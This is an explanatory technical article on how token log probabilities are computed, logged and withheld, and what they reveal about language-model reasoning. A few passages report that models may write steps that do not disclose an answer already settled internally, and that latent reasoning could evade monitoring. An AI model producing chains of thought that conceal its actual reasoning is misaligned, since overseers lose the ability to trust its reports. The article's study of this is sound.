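# Token-level confidence displays for language models and what they reveal about reasoning

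## What does a log of token probabilities show?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A log of token probabilities records the probability of each token in the text, often alongside a few of the most likely alternatives. Developers get these logs from models they run themselves or from some companies' APIs, the interfaces through which a program calls a model. They use the logs to colour words by confidence and to find doubtful answers. Some also use them to judge whether a model that writes out its reasoning is actually reasoning, but whether the logs can show this depends on what the probabilities measure.

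### From logits to logprobs

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, describe the last stage of the process. The network multiplies the output of its final layer by a large matrix, which yields one raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the probability of token $i$ is

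$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. For example, if a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same result, because only the gaps between scores matter. A token's probability therefore depends on how its score compares with the other candidates' scores, and two equally good wordings have to split the probability between them.

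The software then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities (settings such as temperature may reshape them first). It appends the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each choice thus becomes part of the context for all later ones. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, write the probability of the token $x_t$ at position $t$ as

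$$P(x_t) = \Pr(x_t \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where the earlier tokens include both the prompt and whatever the model has written so far.

Logs usually hold the natural logarithm of this probability, called the logprob. Raising $e$ to the logprob recovers the probability, so a logprob of 0 means 100%, -0.105 means 90%, -0.693 means 50%, -2.303 means 10% and -4.605 means 1%. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so the text's logprob is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide for developers, includes GPT-4o's 14-token reply to a request for the blue heart emoji and its name. The least likely token had a probability of 89%, but the full reply had a probability of only 72%.

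A second quantity, token entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one position:

$$H_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, 1 bit when two tokens have half each, and 2.58 bits when six tokens are equally likely. Entropy does not depend on which token the software then picks, as *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) points out.

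Computing entropy exactly requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but APIs return only a short list. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) assign the probability left over from the top 20 tokens to a single extra token called "other". They note that this probably underestimates the true entropy slightly. *Don't Blink* (2026) instead rescales the top 20 probabilities to sum to 1. Entropy figures from different tools may therefore differ a little even for the same model and text.

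### An invented log

Suppose someone asks a model how much 18 pens cost if 3 pens cost 4 pounds. The log below is invented, including its numbers, and simplified so that each word or symbol is one token.

| Step | Tokens written, with probabilities | Top alternative at each position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (0.96), pens (0.99), cost (0.98), 4 (0.99), pounds (0.98) | Three (0.02), pen (0.004), for (0.01), £ (0.006), GBP (0.01) |
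| 2 | Split (0.46), 18 (0.97), into (0.99), groups (0.98), of (0.99), 3 (0.99) | One (0.41), the (0.02), by (0.006), sets (0.01), with (0.003), three (0.007) |
| 3 | 18 (0.98), / (0.97), 3 (0.99), = (0.99), 6 (0.99) | That (0.01), ÷ (0.02), 6 (0.002), is (0.005), 5 (0.001) |
| 4 | 6 (0.97), × (0.96), 4 (0.99), = (0.99), 24 (0.99) | Each (0.02), * (0.03), 3 (0.004), is (0.005), 20 (0.001) |
| 5 | Answer (0.96), : (0.98), 24 (0.99), pounds (0.98) | So (0.03), is (0.01), £ (0.005), . (0.01) |

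Of the 25 tokens, 24 have probabilities above 0.95, and the other, "Split", has 0.46. The next most likely token at that position was "One", at 0.41, which would have begun the other common method, finding the price of one pen first. A third candidate, "First", had 0.06. If the remaining 0.07 is treated as a single token, the entropy at that position is about 1.55 bits, compared with about 0.08 bits where the chosen token has a probability of 0.99. If "First" had been sampled instead, the logged probability would have been 0.06 rather than 0.46, but the entropy would have been the same.

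The product of all 25 probabilities is 0.29, so this exact text had a 29% chance of appearing, but the other method also leads to 24 pounds.

### What a token probability measures

The 0.99 beside "24" in step 4 means that, given the prompt and everything written up to "6 × 4 =", the model put 99% of its probability on "24" as the next token. It does not mean there is a 99% chance that 18 pens cost 24 pounds. If step 3 had wrongly ended in "5", step 4 might read "5 × 4 = 20" with probabilities just as high, since every token in it follows properly from the mistake. Wen and colleagues also mention that a model can generate later steps confidently on top of an earlier error.

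*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) drew an early distinction between uncertainty over tokens, which logprobs represent, and uncertainty over the claim those tokens express. If a claim has many paraphrases, each may get a low probability even when the model has no real doubt about the claim. One could in principle add up the probabilities of all the paraphrases, but a complex claim has far too many to list.

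An example from Wen and colleagues has both kinds of misleading number in one response: a high probability on an error and a low probability on a harmless choice of words. A Llama model, one of Meta's openly released models, had to track football players through a series of position swaps. It wrote that a player was now "left" midfielder when the swap had made her "right" midfielder, and it gave the wrong word a probability of 0.773 and the correct one 0.222. Later, it began its closing sentence with "At", as in "At the end of the match", and gave that token a probability of 0.252. The alternatives were "After" at 0.222 and "Now" at 0.173, and continuations from all three reported the same final position. Someone checking the log for low probabilities would therefore flag "At" before the error.

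Coin flips show even more plainly that a token probability can accurately predict what a model will write and still be useless for estimating the odds of the event described. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin, five times with the word "fair" in the prompt and five times without. Both models wrote "heads" every time with a probability of almost exactly 1, whereas a fair coin would give 0.5. In ordinary chat, the same models could describe the right odds.

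A token probability can bear on whether a claim is true if the token is itself a verdict on that claim. Lin and colleagues appended a true-or-false question to the model's answer and read off the probability of the token "True". This probability is about the claim, though it can still be wrong. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model had to judge whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace held enough information to answer certain questions in full. For a question that the article covered only in part, the model answered "True" with a probability of 99.59%. The guide concludes that such confidence measures certainty in the classification, not its correctness.

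### Chains of thought and reasoning models

The pens log has five steps because the model wrote out its working. Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to produce it by putting eight worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, the steps and the answer. This more than doubled the score of the largest GPT and PaLM models they tried on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems like the one about pens. It helped very little or lowered scores on problems that needed only one step.

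A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without worked examples in the prompt because its developers trained it to, usually by reinforcement learning. During this training, the model produces many attempts, and an automatic procedure rewards the better ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this process unusually openly. For its first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded a correct final answer and a correct format, which required the reasoning to appear between designated tags, and did not otherwise constrain the reasoning. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer.

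That reward favours whatever text tends to precede a right answer, whether or not the text helped produce it, so anyone reading the steps can't assume that they led to the answer.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide to its API, gives the usual length of a reasoning chain as several hundred tokens for an easy problem and tens of thousands for a hard one. A log of tens of thousands of probabilities is too long to read number by number, which is one reason tools condense the probabilities into a score for each step.

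### Three meanings of "deliberating"

When token probabilities stay high throughout a chain of reasoning, a reader may wonder whether the model is deliberating. People use "deliberating" in at least three senses, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

They may mean that the text weighs alternatives, for example by considering two methods or by going back over an earlier line after the word "wait". A reader can check this without a log. R1-Zero's text came to look more like this during training, and DeepSeek reports a sudden rise in the word "wait" in its reflections. But the appearance of deliberation is partly style. DeepSeek began training the released R1 model with thousands of examples chosen to show a conversational, human-like thinking process, so some of the model's style came from those examples. *Position* (2025) argues that treating intermediate tokens as thoughts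 is wishful and creates false confidence.

A stronger meaning is that the answer is still open when the model starts writing, and the steps determine it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares chains of thought to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into their reasoning. In performative reasoning, by contrast, the model has already settled on an answer internally but keeps writing steps that do not disclose it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in the same two models. On questions that mostly call for recall, they could often read the eventual answer from the network's internal activity near the start of the chain. On graduate-level science questions, the answer usually emerged more gradually, along with the text.

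The pens log doesn't distinguish these patterns. The probability of 0.46 at "Split" shows that the choice of method was open, but both methods give 24, so the answer may have been fixed before the first token. It may just as well have depended on the division in step 3.

Finally, people may mean that the network does a lot of computation. The number of operations hardly distinguishes one token from another, because a standard transformer spends the same amount of computation on every token (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024, *Mixture-of-Depths*). Chen and colleagues instead measure how late the prediction settles. They apply the final matrix to every layer's output to get a provisional prediction at each depth, and count a token as "deep-thinking" if its prediction comes close to the final one only in roughly the last 15% of layers. In their example, words such as "and" and "is" often settle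 early, while numbers after an equals sign settle late. After the model first wrote the answer "13", later repetitions of it settled at gradually earlier layers. An ordinary log holds only the final layer's probabilities, so a reader can't tell from it whether a token at 0.99 settled early or late.

More computation doesn't necessarily mean that the written steps contribute to the answer. To separate the effect of computation from that of the steps, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. This gave the models extra tokens to compute over but no written steps, and they did about as well as with no chain of thought. These were 2022 models without reasoning training, so the result may not apply to current ones.

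A model can also reason without writing out its steps. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) describes a model that does part of its reasoning in internal states that never become words. Next-token probabilities are undefined for those stretches, so there are none to log. The possibility has since moved closer to commercial products. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) discusses a press report that OpenAI built its Astra model on a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor.

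From here on, unless noted otherwise, "deliberation" means that the written steps change or settle an answer that is still open. This is the meaning that matters to someone reading a chain of thought to find out where an answer came from.

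## How does inference software produce the numbers?

Softmax turns logits into probabilities, but inference software often changes the logits before it draws a token. The software may log the probabilities from before or after those changes, so one model can produce different logs for the same text. The documentation of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, describes the process in enough detail to trace a single token through it.

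### From logits to a logged value

The logits come from a forward pass, which is one run of the network over the text so far. According to vLLM's reference page for its sampler, the component that picks tokens, the program then works in this order:

1. If the developer asked for raw logprobs, it computes them at once from the unmodified logits.
2. It rules out forbidden tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero.
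3. It adds any bias the developer has set for particular tokens, then applies penalties, which usually lower the logits of tokens already in the text.
4. It divides every logit by the temperature.
5. It removes unlikely tokens. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most likely ones. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
6. It draws one token at random, weighted by the probabilities that remain.
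7. It looks up the logprobs of the drawn token and of the most likely alternatives, and returns them.

At temperature 0, vLLM skips steps 4 to 6 and simply takes the token with the highest logit, which is known as greedy decoding.

Penalties can matter in mathematical text, where the same numbers often repeat. Suppose three candidate tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 1, and a penalty subtracts 1 from the first because that token has already appeared. Its probability falls from 0.84 to 0.67, although the network's output has not changed.

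### Raw and processed values

With a vocabulary of only these three tokens and no penalty, the same logits give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at temperature 1. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits to 8, 4 and 2. This also doubles the gaps between them, so the probabilities become 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002. If the developer instead keeps temperature 1 and sets top-p to 0.8, the first token's probability already exceeds the threshold, so the software removes the other two tokens and the first token's probability becomes 1.00.

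| What the log holds | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.76 bits |
| Processed values, temperature 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.15 bits |
| Processed values, temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

The three displays come from the same internal state. A tool that colours tokens below 0.9 would flag the first token in the raw log but not in either processed log. A run of steps may therefore look near-certain because of a sampling setting, and readers can't interpret it without knowing whether the software recorded raw or processed values.

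In vLLM, the `logprobs_mode` setting determines which values are reported. Its four options are `raw_logprobs`, `processed_logprobs`, `raw_logits` and `processed_logits`, and vLLM's user guide gives `raw_logprobs` as the default. According to a comment in the sampler's code, vLLM's earlier engine, V0, logged the values it used for sampling, after penalties and temperature. Logs from the two engines are comparable only if the developer sampled at temperature 1 without penalties or truncation.

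The change caused trouble for PipelineRL, a training system described in *vLLM V0 to V1*, a post from ServiceNow AI. PipelineRL expected processed values but got raw ones from the new engine. The meaning of "processed" has also changed. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user reported worse training after an upgrade, and a reply pointed out that processed values were now taken after top-k and top-p truncation as well.

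vLLM's code is still changing. According to the release notes for *v0.29.0*, that version made a rewritten core the default for all models. *Model Runner V2* explains that this core finds the highest logits first and computes logprobs only for those. A developer can check whether the values are raw by running one prompt at two non-zero temperatures and comparing the probabilities listed at the first position, where the preceding text is identical. If they barely change, the values are raw.

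Processed values can also fall when the temperature is lowered from 0.1 to 0, even though the choice of token becomes stricter. The sampler's code doesn't divide the logits by the temperature when it is 0, so the logged value for the first token in the example would be 0.84, compared with 1.00 at temperature 0.1.

Raw values avoid this, but sampling settings still affect which token is chosen, and so which value is logged. In the example, plain sampling at temperature 1 picks the third token about 4% of the time, and the log then shows 0.04. Over many draws, the chosen token's raw probability averages 0.73. Greedy decoding always picks the first token, so the log always shows 0.84. A raw log from greedy decoding therefore tends to show higher probabilities than one from the same model at temperature 1, even where the underlying distributions are identical.

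### Short lists, split words and forced tokens

A log includes only a short list of alternatives, often 20 at most, though vLLM adds the chosen token if it falls outside that list. A request for five alternatives from vLLM therefore returns five or six entries. A reply in another forum thread, *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, suggests giving a missing token a default log probability such as -100. This arbitrary placeholder corresponds to a probability of about 4 in 10^44 and would badly distort any average that included it. We can infer from the log only that the missing token is no more likely than the last alternative on the list.

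If a tool pools the missing tokens into one "other" token before computing entropy, as Toney-Wails and Wails did, the true entropy is

$$H = H_{\text{pooled}} + r \, H_{\text{rest}}$$

where $H_{\text{pooled}}$ is the tool's figure, $r$ is the probability left over for the missing tokens, and $H_{\text{rest}}$ measures how widely that leftover is spread among them. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, $H_{\text{rest}}$ can be at most about 17.2 bits. If the list covers 99.9% of the probability, the tool misses at most 0.02 bits. If the list covers 95%, it could miss as much as 0.86 bits, though the real error will usually be much smaller because the leftover is rarely spread evenly. The estimate is thus least reliable where the model is most uncertain, and those are usually the positions people want to find. Developers who run vLLM themselves can avoid the problem by requesting the whole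 vocabulary.

Splitting words into tokens creates a different distortion. When a word takes several tokens, the first often narrows the options so much that the rest are nearly certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) lists tokens that continue or complete a word as an example of positions where one candidate has nearly all the probability. Suppose a model writes "photosynthesis" as "photo" (0.60), "synth" (0.99) and "esis" (1.00). The probability of the whole word is the product, 0.59, but the mean is 0.86, and a colour display would show most of the word as certain. The 0.60 also covers "photograph" and every other word that might begin with the same token. Models with different vocabularies split words differently, so their average token probabilities aren't directly comparable.

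Some tokens get a probability of 1.00 because the required output format allows no other token. Programs often need output in a fixed format, such as JSON with particular fields. According to AWS's documentation for running vLLM on its Neuron chips, the software works out which tokens the format allows next and masks the logits of all the others before sampling. If the format allows only the third token in the example above, that token's probability rises from 0.04 to 1.00. If it allows the second and third, they get 0.73 and 0.27, which shows how the model ranks those two but not that a disallowed token originally had a higher probability.

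Logging raw values may not remove the effect of the format mask. *vLLM V1 GPUModelRunner Deep Dive*, a guide to the program's code, places the mask between the forward pass and sampling. If the sampler receives logits that are already masked, the "raw" logprobs it computes will also reflect the mask. The log can then fill with brackets, quotation marks and field names whose probabilities of 1.00 come from the format rather than the model.

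A log can also cover text that the model didn't write. vLLM's older engine had an option called `prompt_logprobs` that kept a set of logits for each token of the prompt, and the current engine still supports the option. A developer could put "6 × 4 = 25" in the prompt and read off the probability of "25", or score a chain of thought that a different model wrote. This number is the probability that the model would have written that token there. A display that colours a whole conversation should mark which parts the developer supplied, because the model didn't generate those tokens.

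### Why repeated runs return different numbers

Sending the same prompt twice with the same settings may give slightly different logprobs because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a total that rounds back to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added next. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

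The order of addition changes between runs because it depends on the other requests the server is processing. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers save time by processing requests from several users together in a batch, which differs from one moment to the next. The routines on the graphics processor (GPU) split up their sums according to the size of the batch, so the numbers for the same request can be added in a different order.

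The numbers vary mainly because server load, and with it batch size, varies, according to a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that Willison (2025) quotes. The post rejects an older explanation, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, because a typical forward pass contains no operation whose result depends on finishing order. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) credits the same work with tracing the problem to normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. The remedy is to write these operations so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building such routines into SGLang, another program for running models.

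To measure how much the probabilities vary, Fu and colleagues ran ten exam-style questions 50 times each alongside other prompts, on four models and four kinds of processor. They compared the runs only up to the point where the texts first differed. About 90% of the entries in the top-ten lists varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The first figure mostly reflects small probabilities, since about 90% of the listed probabilities were below 0.1. Variation was substantial for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 and 1.

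The logits themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the softmax. For a small change in a token's logit, its probability changes by roughly

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z$$

If the logit rises by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 becomes only 0.991. High probabilities therefore change little between runs whether or not the token is correct, so seeing the same 0.99 on a second run is no further evidence that the token is correct.

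In the middle range, rounding can change the text itself. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy runs on the same question that produced identical text up to a certain token. At that token, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other, so the runs continued with different words. The gap in the first run is about as wide as the one between "Split" (0.46) and "One" (0.41) in the pens log. If that prompt were run again at temperature 0, the answer might begin with the other method, and every later number in the log would then belong to a different text.

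Such splits have more chances to occur and more room to grow in long chains of thought. Yuan and colleagues ran a small DeepSeek reasoning model with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In BF16, the outputs diverged on more than 90% of the problems in MATH500, a set of mathematics questions, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On AIME 2024, BF16 accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, though this test has only 30 problems, so one answer shifts the score by 3.3 points. Because FP32 needs twice the memory, they also tried storing the weights in BF16 and doing the arithmetic in FP32, which used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

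Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Fu and colleagues repeated runs on a single GPU with batches of 2 to 16, while Yuan and colleagues compared hardware set-ups with two or four GPUs and batches of 8 to 32. Neither result supports a rule of thumb for correcting a log.

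### Why training and sampling systems disagree

A larger disagreement can arise when two programs score the same text with the same model. This happens routinely in the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. One program, such as vLLM, writes the attempts quickly, and another recomputes the probabilities of those tokens to adjust the model's weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) attributes the disagreement to the programs using different routines for the same mathematics and adding numbers in different orders.

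The paper gives an example from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. With greedy decoding, the sampling program wrote a sentence beginning "The problem states that there exist real numbers". Both programs gave most of the tokens almost identical logprobs. But where the sampling program wrote "that", the training program's most likely token was a colon and a line break, with a logprob of -0.577, or 56%, so it would have written that instead. In a separate training run on a smaller Qwen model, the average gap per token was small, but the largest gaps in logprob were close to 1, meaning one program gave a token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

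Confident tokens hide most of this mismatch too. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yu, Zhao and colleagues express it as a shift in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. If the training program gives a token probability $p$, the sampling program gives it $q$, and $\varepsilon$ is the log-odds under training minus the log-odds under sampling, then

$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

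With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a token with probability 0.50 in the training program has probability 0.38 in the sampling program, but a token at 0.99 still has 0.98. Yu and colleagues measured $\varepsilon$ and found that its typical size hardly depended on the model's confidence. The underlying difference between the programs is therefore about as large at 0.99 as at 0.50, but it is barely visible in the logged probabilities at 0.99.

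Extreme shifts were much more common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks a token goes through, which then affects all the later layers.

Such differences can ruin training. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compares ordinary vLLM with a sampling program built to match the training program's logprobs bit for bit. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the run with vLLM began to degrade after step 280, and its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The run with matching logprobs kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753.

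How much this mismatch affects a logged score depends on how much text the score covers. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured a gap of 0.0008 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token between unmodified vLLM in BF16 and a training program. That gap would hardly change the mean logprob of a step. But over a 10,000-token chain of thought, the same average gap adds up to 8 nats, and the two programs' probabilities for the whole text would typically differ by a factor of about 3,000.

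## Which models still return token probabilities?

A developer who uses a model through a company's API can log only what the company returns. At the end of 2026, the leading companies return few or no token probabilities for models that reason before answering. Open-weight models don't have this restriction, because anyone can download the weights and run the model themselves.

| Models | Token probabilities at the end of 2026 |
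|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Anthropic's Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | No |
| Google's Gemini 3 series | No, according to a forum reply |
| Google's Gemini 4 series | Unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek V4 in thinking mode | Probably, since DeepSeek no longer lists them as unsupported |
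| Open-weight models on the developer's own hardware | Yes, including the chain of thought |

### OpenAI

OpenAI added logprobs to its Chat Completions API, the interface for its chat models, in 2023. Developers set `logprobs` to get the log probability of each chosen token and `top_logprobs` to get those of alternatives as well. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, points out that logprobs have been unavailable for reasoning models since the company's first, o1-preview, in 2024. The team that started the thread had used GPT-4o's logprobs to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents. They had to remove the parameter when they switched to GPT-5 mini.

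Logprobs became partly available again once OpenAI let developers turn reasoning off. Its newer models have a "reasoning effort" setting that controls how much they reason before replying, and on some of them the lowest level is "none". In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report getting logprobs from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, though not reliably. Requests that set only `top_logprobs` succeeded but returned no logprobs. Asking for two or more alternatives worked on GPT-5.1 but caused a server error on GPT-5.2. Other GPT-5 models rejected the request with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A logging tool therefore needs to check that a successful response actually contains logprobs.

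According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the logprob parameters whenever reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", which implies that they can still return logprobs when they don't reason. Terra defaults to "medium", so developers have to turn reasoning off themselves. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none". OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) entry for Astra's release on September 3 states that the model doesn't support log probabilities.

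GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on November 17. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit the logprob parameters, with no exception for any effort level. It also tells anyone using "none" to switch to "low", so neither model appears to have a mode without reasoning. Among the cheaper Sol models, GPT-6 Sol, released on September 22, has "none", but GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later, does not.

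Even where logprobs are available, they don't cover hidden reasoning. In OpenAI's newer Responses API, the `message.output_text.logprobs` field holds values for the text of the reply. Reasoning that a developer has to pass back in later requests can be encrypted, so the developer has no readable tokens to match with probabilities.

A developer could set GPT-6 Luna's reasoning mode to "none", ask it to work through a problem step by step in its reply, and log the token probabilities for those steps. The steps would resemble the prompted chains of thought that Wei and colleagues studied in 2022. The log would show how confidently Luna writes steps with its reasoning mode off, which may differ from how it reasons with the mode on.

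### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic lets developers call Claude through OpenAI's software library, mainly so that they can compare models without rewriting their programs. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both `logprobs` and `top_logprobs` as "Ignored". Most unsupported fields cause no error, so a program that asks for probabilities gets a normal reply without them.

This describes the compatibility interface, but Anthropic's own API probably doesn't return logprobs either. For some other ignored fields, such as the one that requests JSON output, Anthropic names a replacement in its own API, but it names none for logprobs. The compatibility interface also leaves out Claude's thinking. Anthropic's own API can return a summary of that thinking, but probabilities for the summary's words would not be probabilities for the original reasoning.

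Google briefly moved in the other direction. In July 2025, it introduced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, with up to 20 alternatives per token. Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". In the post's first example, Gemini 2.5 Flash labels the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The logprob of "Neutral" is -0.0214, or about 98%, compared with 0.8% for "Positive" and 0.4% for "Negative". The example doesn't support so broad a claim, because these numbers measure how strongly the model favoured one label, not how it arrived at it.

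Access was unreliable both before and after that announcement. A developer using Gemini 1.5 Flash reported in *Get logprobs at output token level* that a daily limit blocked requests with logprobs after three calls. Another reported in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that a request to Gemini 2.5 Flash failed a day after it had worked. The preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned logprobs for a time, but users reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the same requests later failed with a message that the model didn't support logprobs.

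The clearest statement about these newer models comes from Google's developer forum. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether the missing values were a bug or a decision. Someone replied in August 2026 that this was "WAI", meaning "working as intended", and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The reply sounds official, but nothing in it identifies the writer as a Google employee. Error messages that other users received make it more credible.

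The evidence on whether Gemini 4 returns logprobs is indirect and weak. Google's migration guide lists settings that developers must remove when they move from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4, including temperature and top-p. Logprobs are not on the list, which could mean that Gemini 4 accepts them, but developers coming from Gemini 3 would probably have no logprob settings left to remove. Google's advice for developers moving from Gemini 2.5 doesn't mention logprobs either, even though they would lose them in that move.

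Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe the capabilities of two Gemini 4 models, Hydrogen and Neon, in some detail but don't mention token probabilities. The models' lowest thinking level is "low", and the older "minimal" setting now produces an error. If these models returned token probabilities, they would probably be for an answer written after hidden reasoning.

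Developers can't easily fall back on Gemini 2.5. Since September 18, Google has limited access to people who were already using those models (Google, 2026). Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a notice dated December 1 that requests for Gemini 2.5 will be rerouted automatically, so an old program may soon reach a different model. A developer in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* found no fields for logprob settings in Google's newer Interactions API, so it may not accept them.

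### DeepSeek and open-weight models

DeepSeek seems to have loosened its restrictions on token probabilities. In its older guide to `deepseek-reasoner`, it listed `logprobs` and `top_logprobs` as unsupported and warned that setting either would cause an error. Developers could read the model's full chain of thought but couldn't get the probabilities of its tokens.

The current guide, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, covers the V4 models. Its list of unsupported parameters still includes temperature, top-p and the two penalties, but no longer includes the logprob settings. The models return their chain of thought in a field called `reasoning_content`, separate from the answer. The guide doesn't specify whether a request for logprobs covers the reasoning, the answer or both. A developer can find out by sending a short question with logprobs turned on and comparing the tokens that have logprobs with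 the two texts.

Developers who run an open-weight model don't depend on a provider's policy for access to token probabilities. vLLM can log them for the chain of thought as well as the answer, because it processes both as ordinary output. The main limit is storage. For a chain of 10,000 tokens, logging the top 20 candidates at each position produces 200,000 entries. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, logging the full distributions produces 1.5 billion values, or about 6 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. Developers can also choose whether to log raw or processed values. With access to the model itself, they can record its internal activations or stop a chain partway through, which they couldn't do with only a log of probabilities.

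Some companies host open-weight models for developers without suitable hardware. EmpirioLabs' *Gemma 4 26B-A4B* lists reasoning and logprobs among the features of one such model, which Google released. EmpirioLabs stores the weights in an 8-bit format, which is less precise than BF16, so its probabilities may differ somewhat from those of a BF16 copy. Developers may also need to check whether a host returns logprobs for the reasoning as well as the answer.

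### Why companies withhold them

OpenAI's guides to GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 give instructions but no reasons, and the reply on Google's forum gives no reasons either, so what follows is largely inference.

Providers that withhold token probabilities likely do so partly because the probabilities reveal information about the model. Research published in 2024 showed that detailed probabilities from an API can leak facts about a model's internal structure that its developer has kept secret. The probabilities could also help a competitor train a model to imitate the original. A log with 20 candidates per token adds 10,000 numbers to a 500-token reply, showing how the model ranked its options for each token.

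Leakage doesn't fully explain why OpenAI blocks logprobs at reasoning effort "low" and above. GPT-6 Luna presumably uses the same weights whether or not it reasons first, so someone who wanted to study those weights could still collect logprobs with effort set to "none".

Companies that hide the chain of thought have another reason to withhold token probabilities, because a full log of the reasoning would reveal that text. A company could still return probabilities for the answer alone, but they would be hard to interpret because they also depend on the hidden reasoning. In the pens example, a hidden chain might already contain "6 × 4 = 24". The "24" in the answer could then have a probability of 0.99 just because the model was copying its own result.

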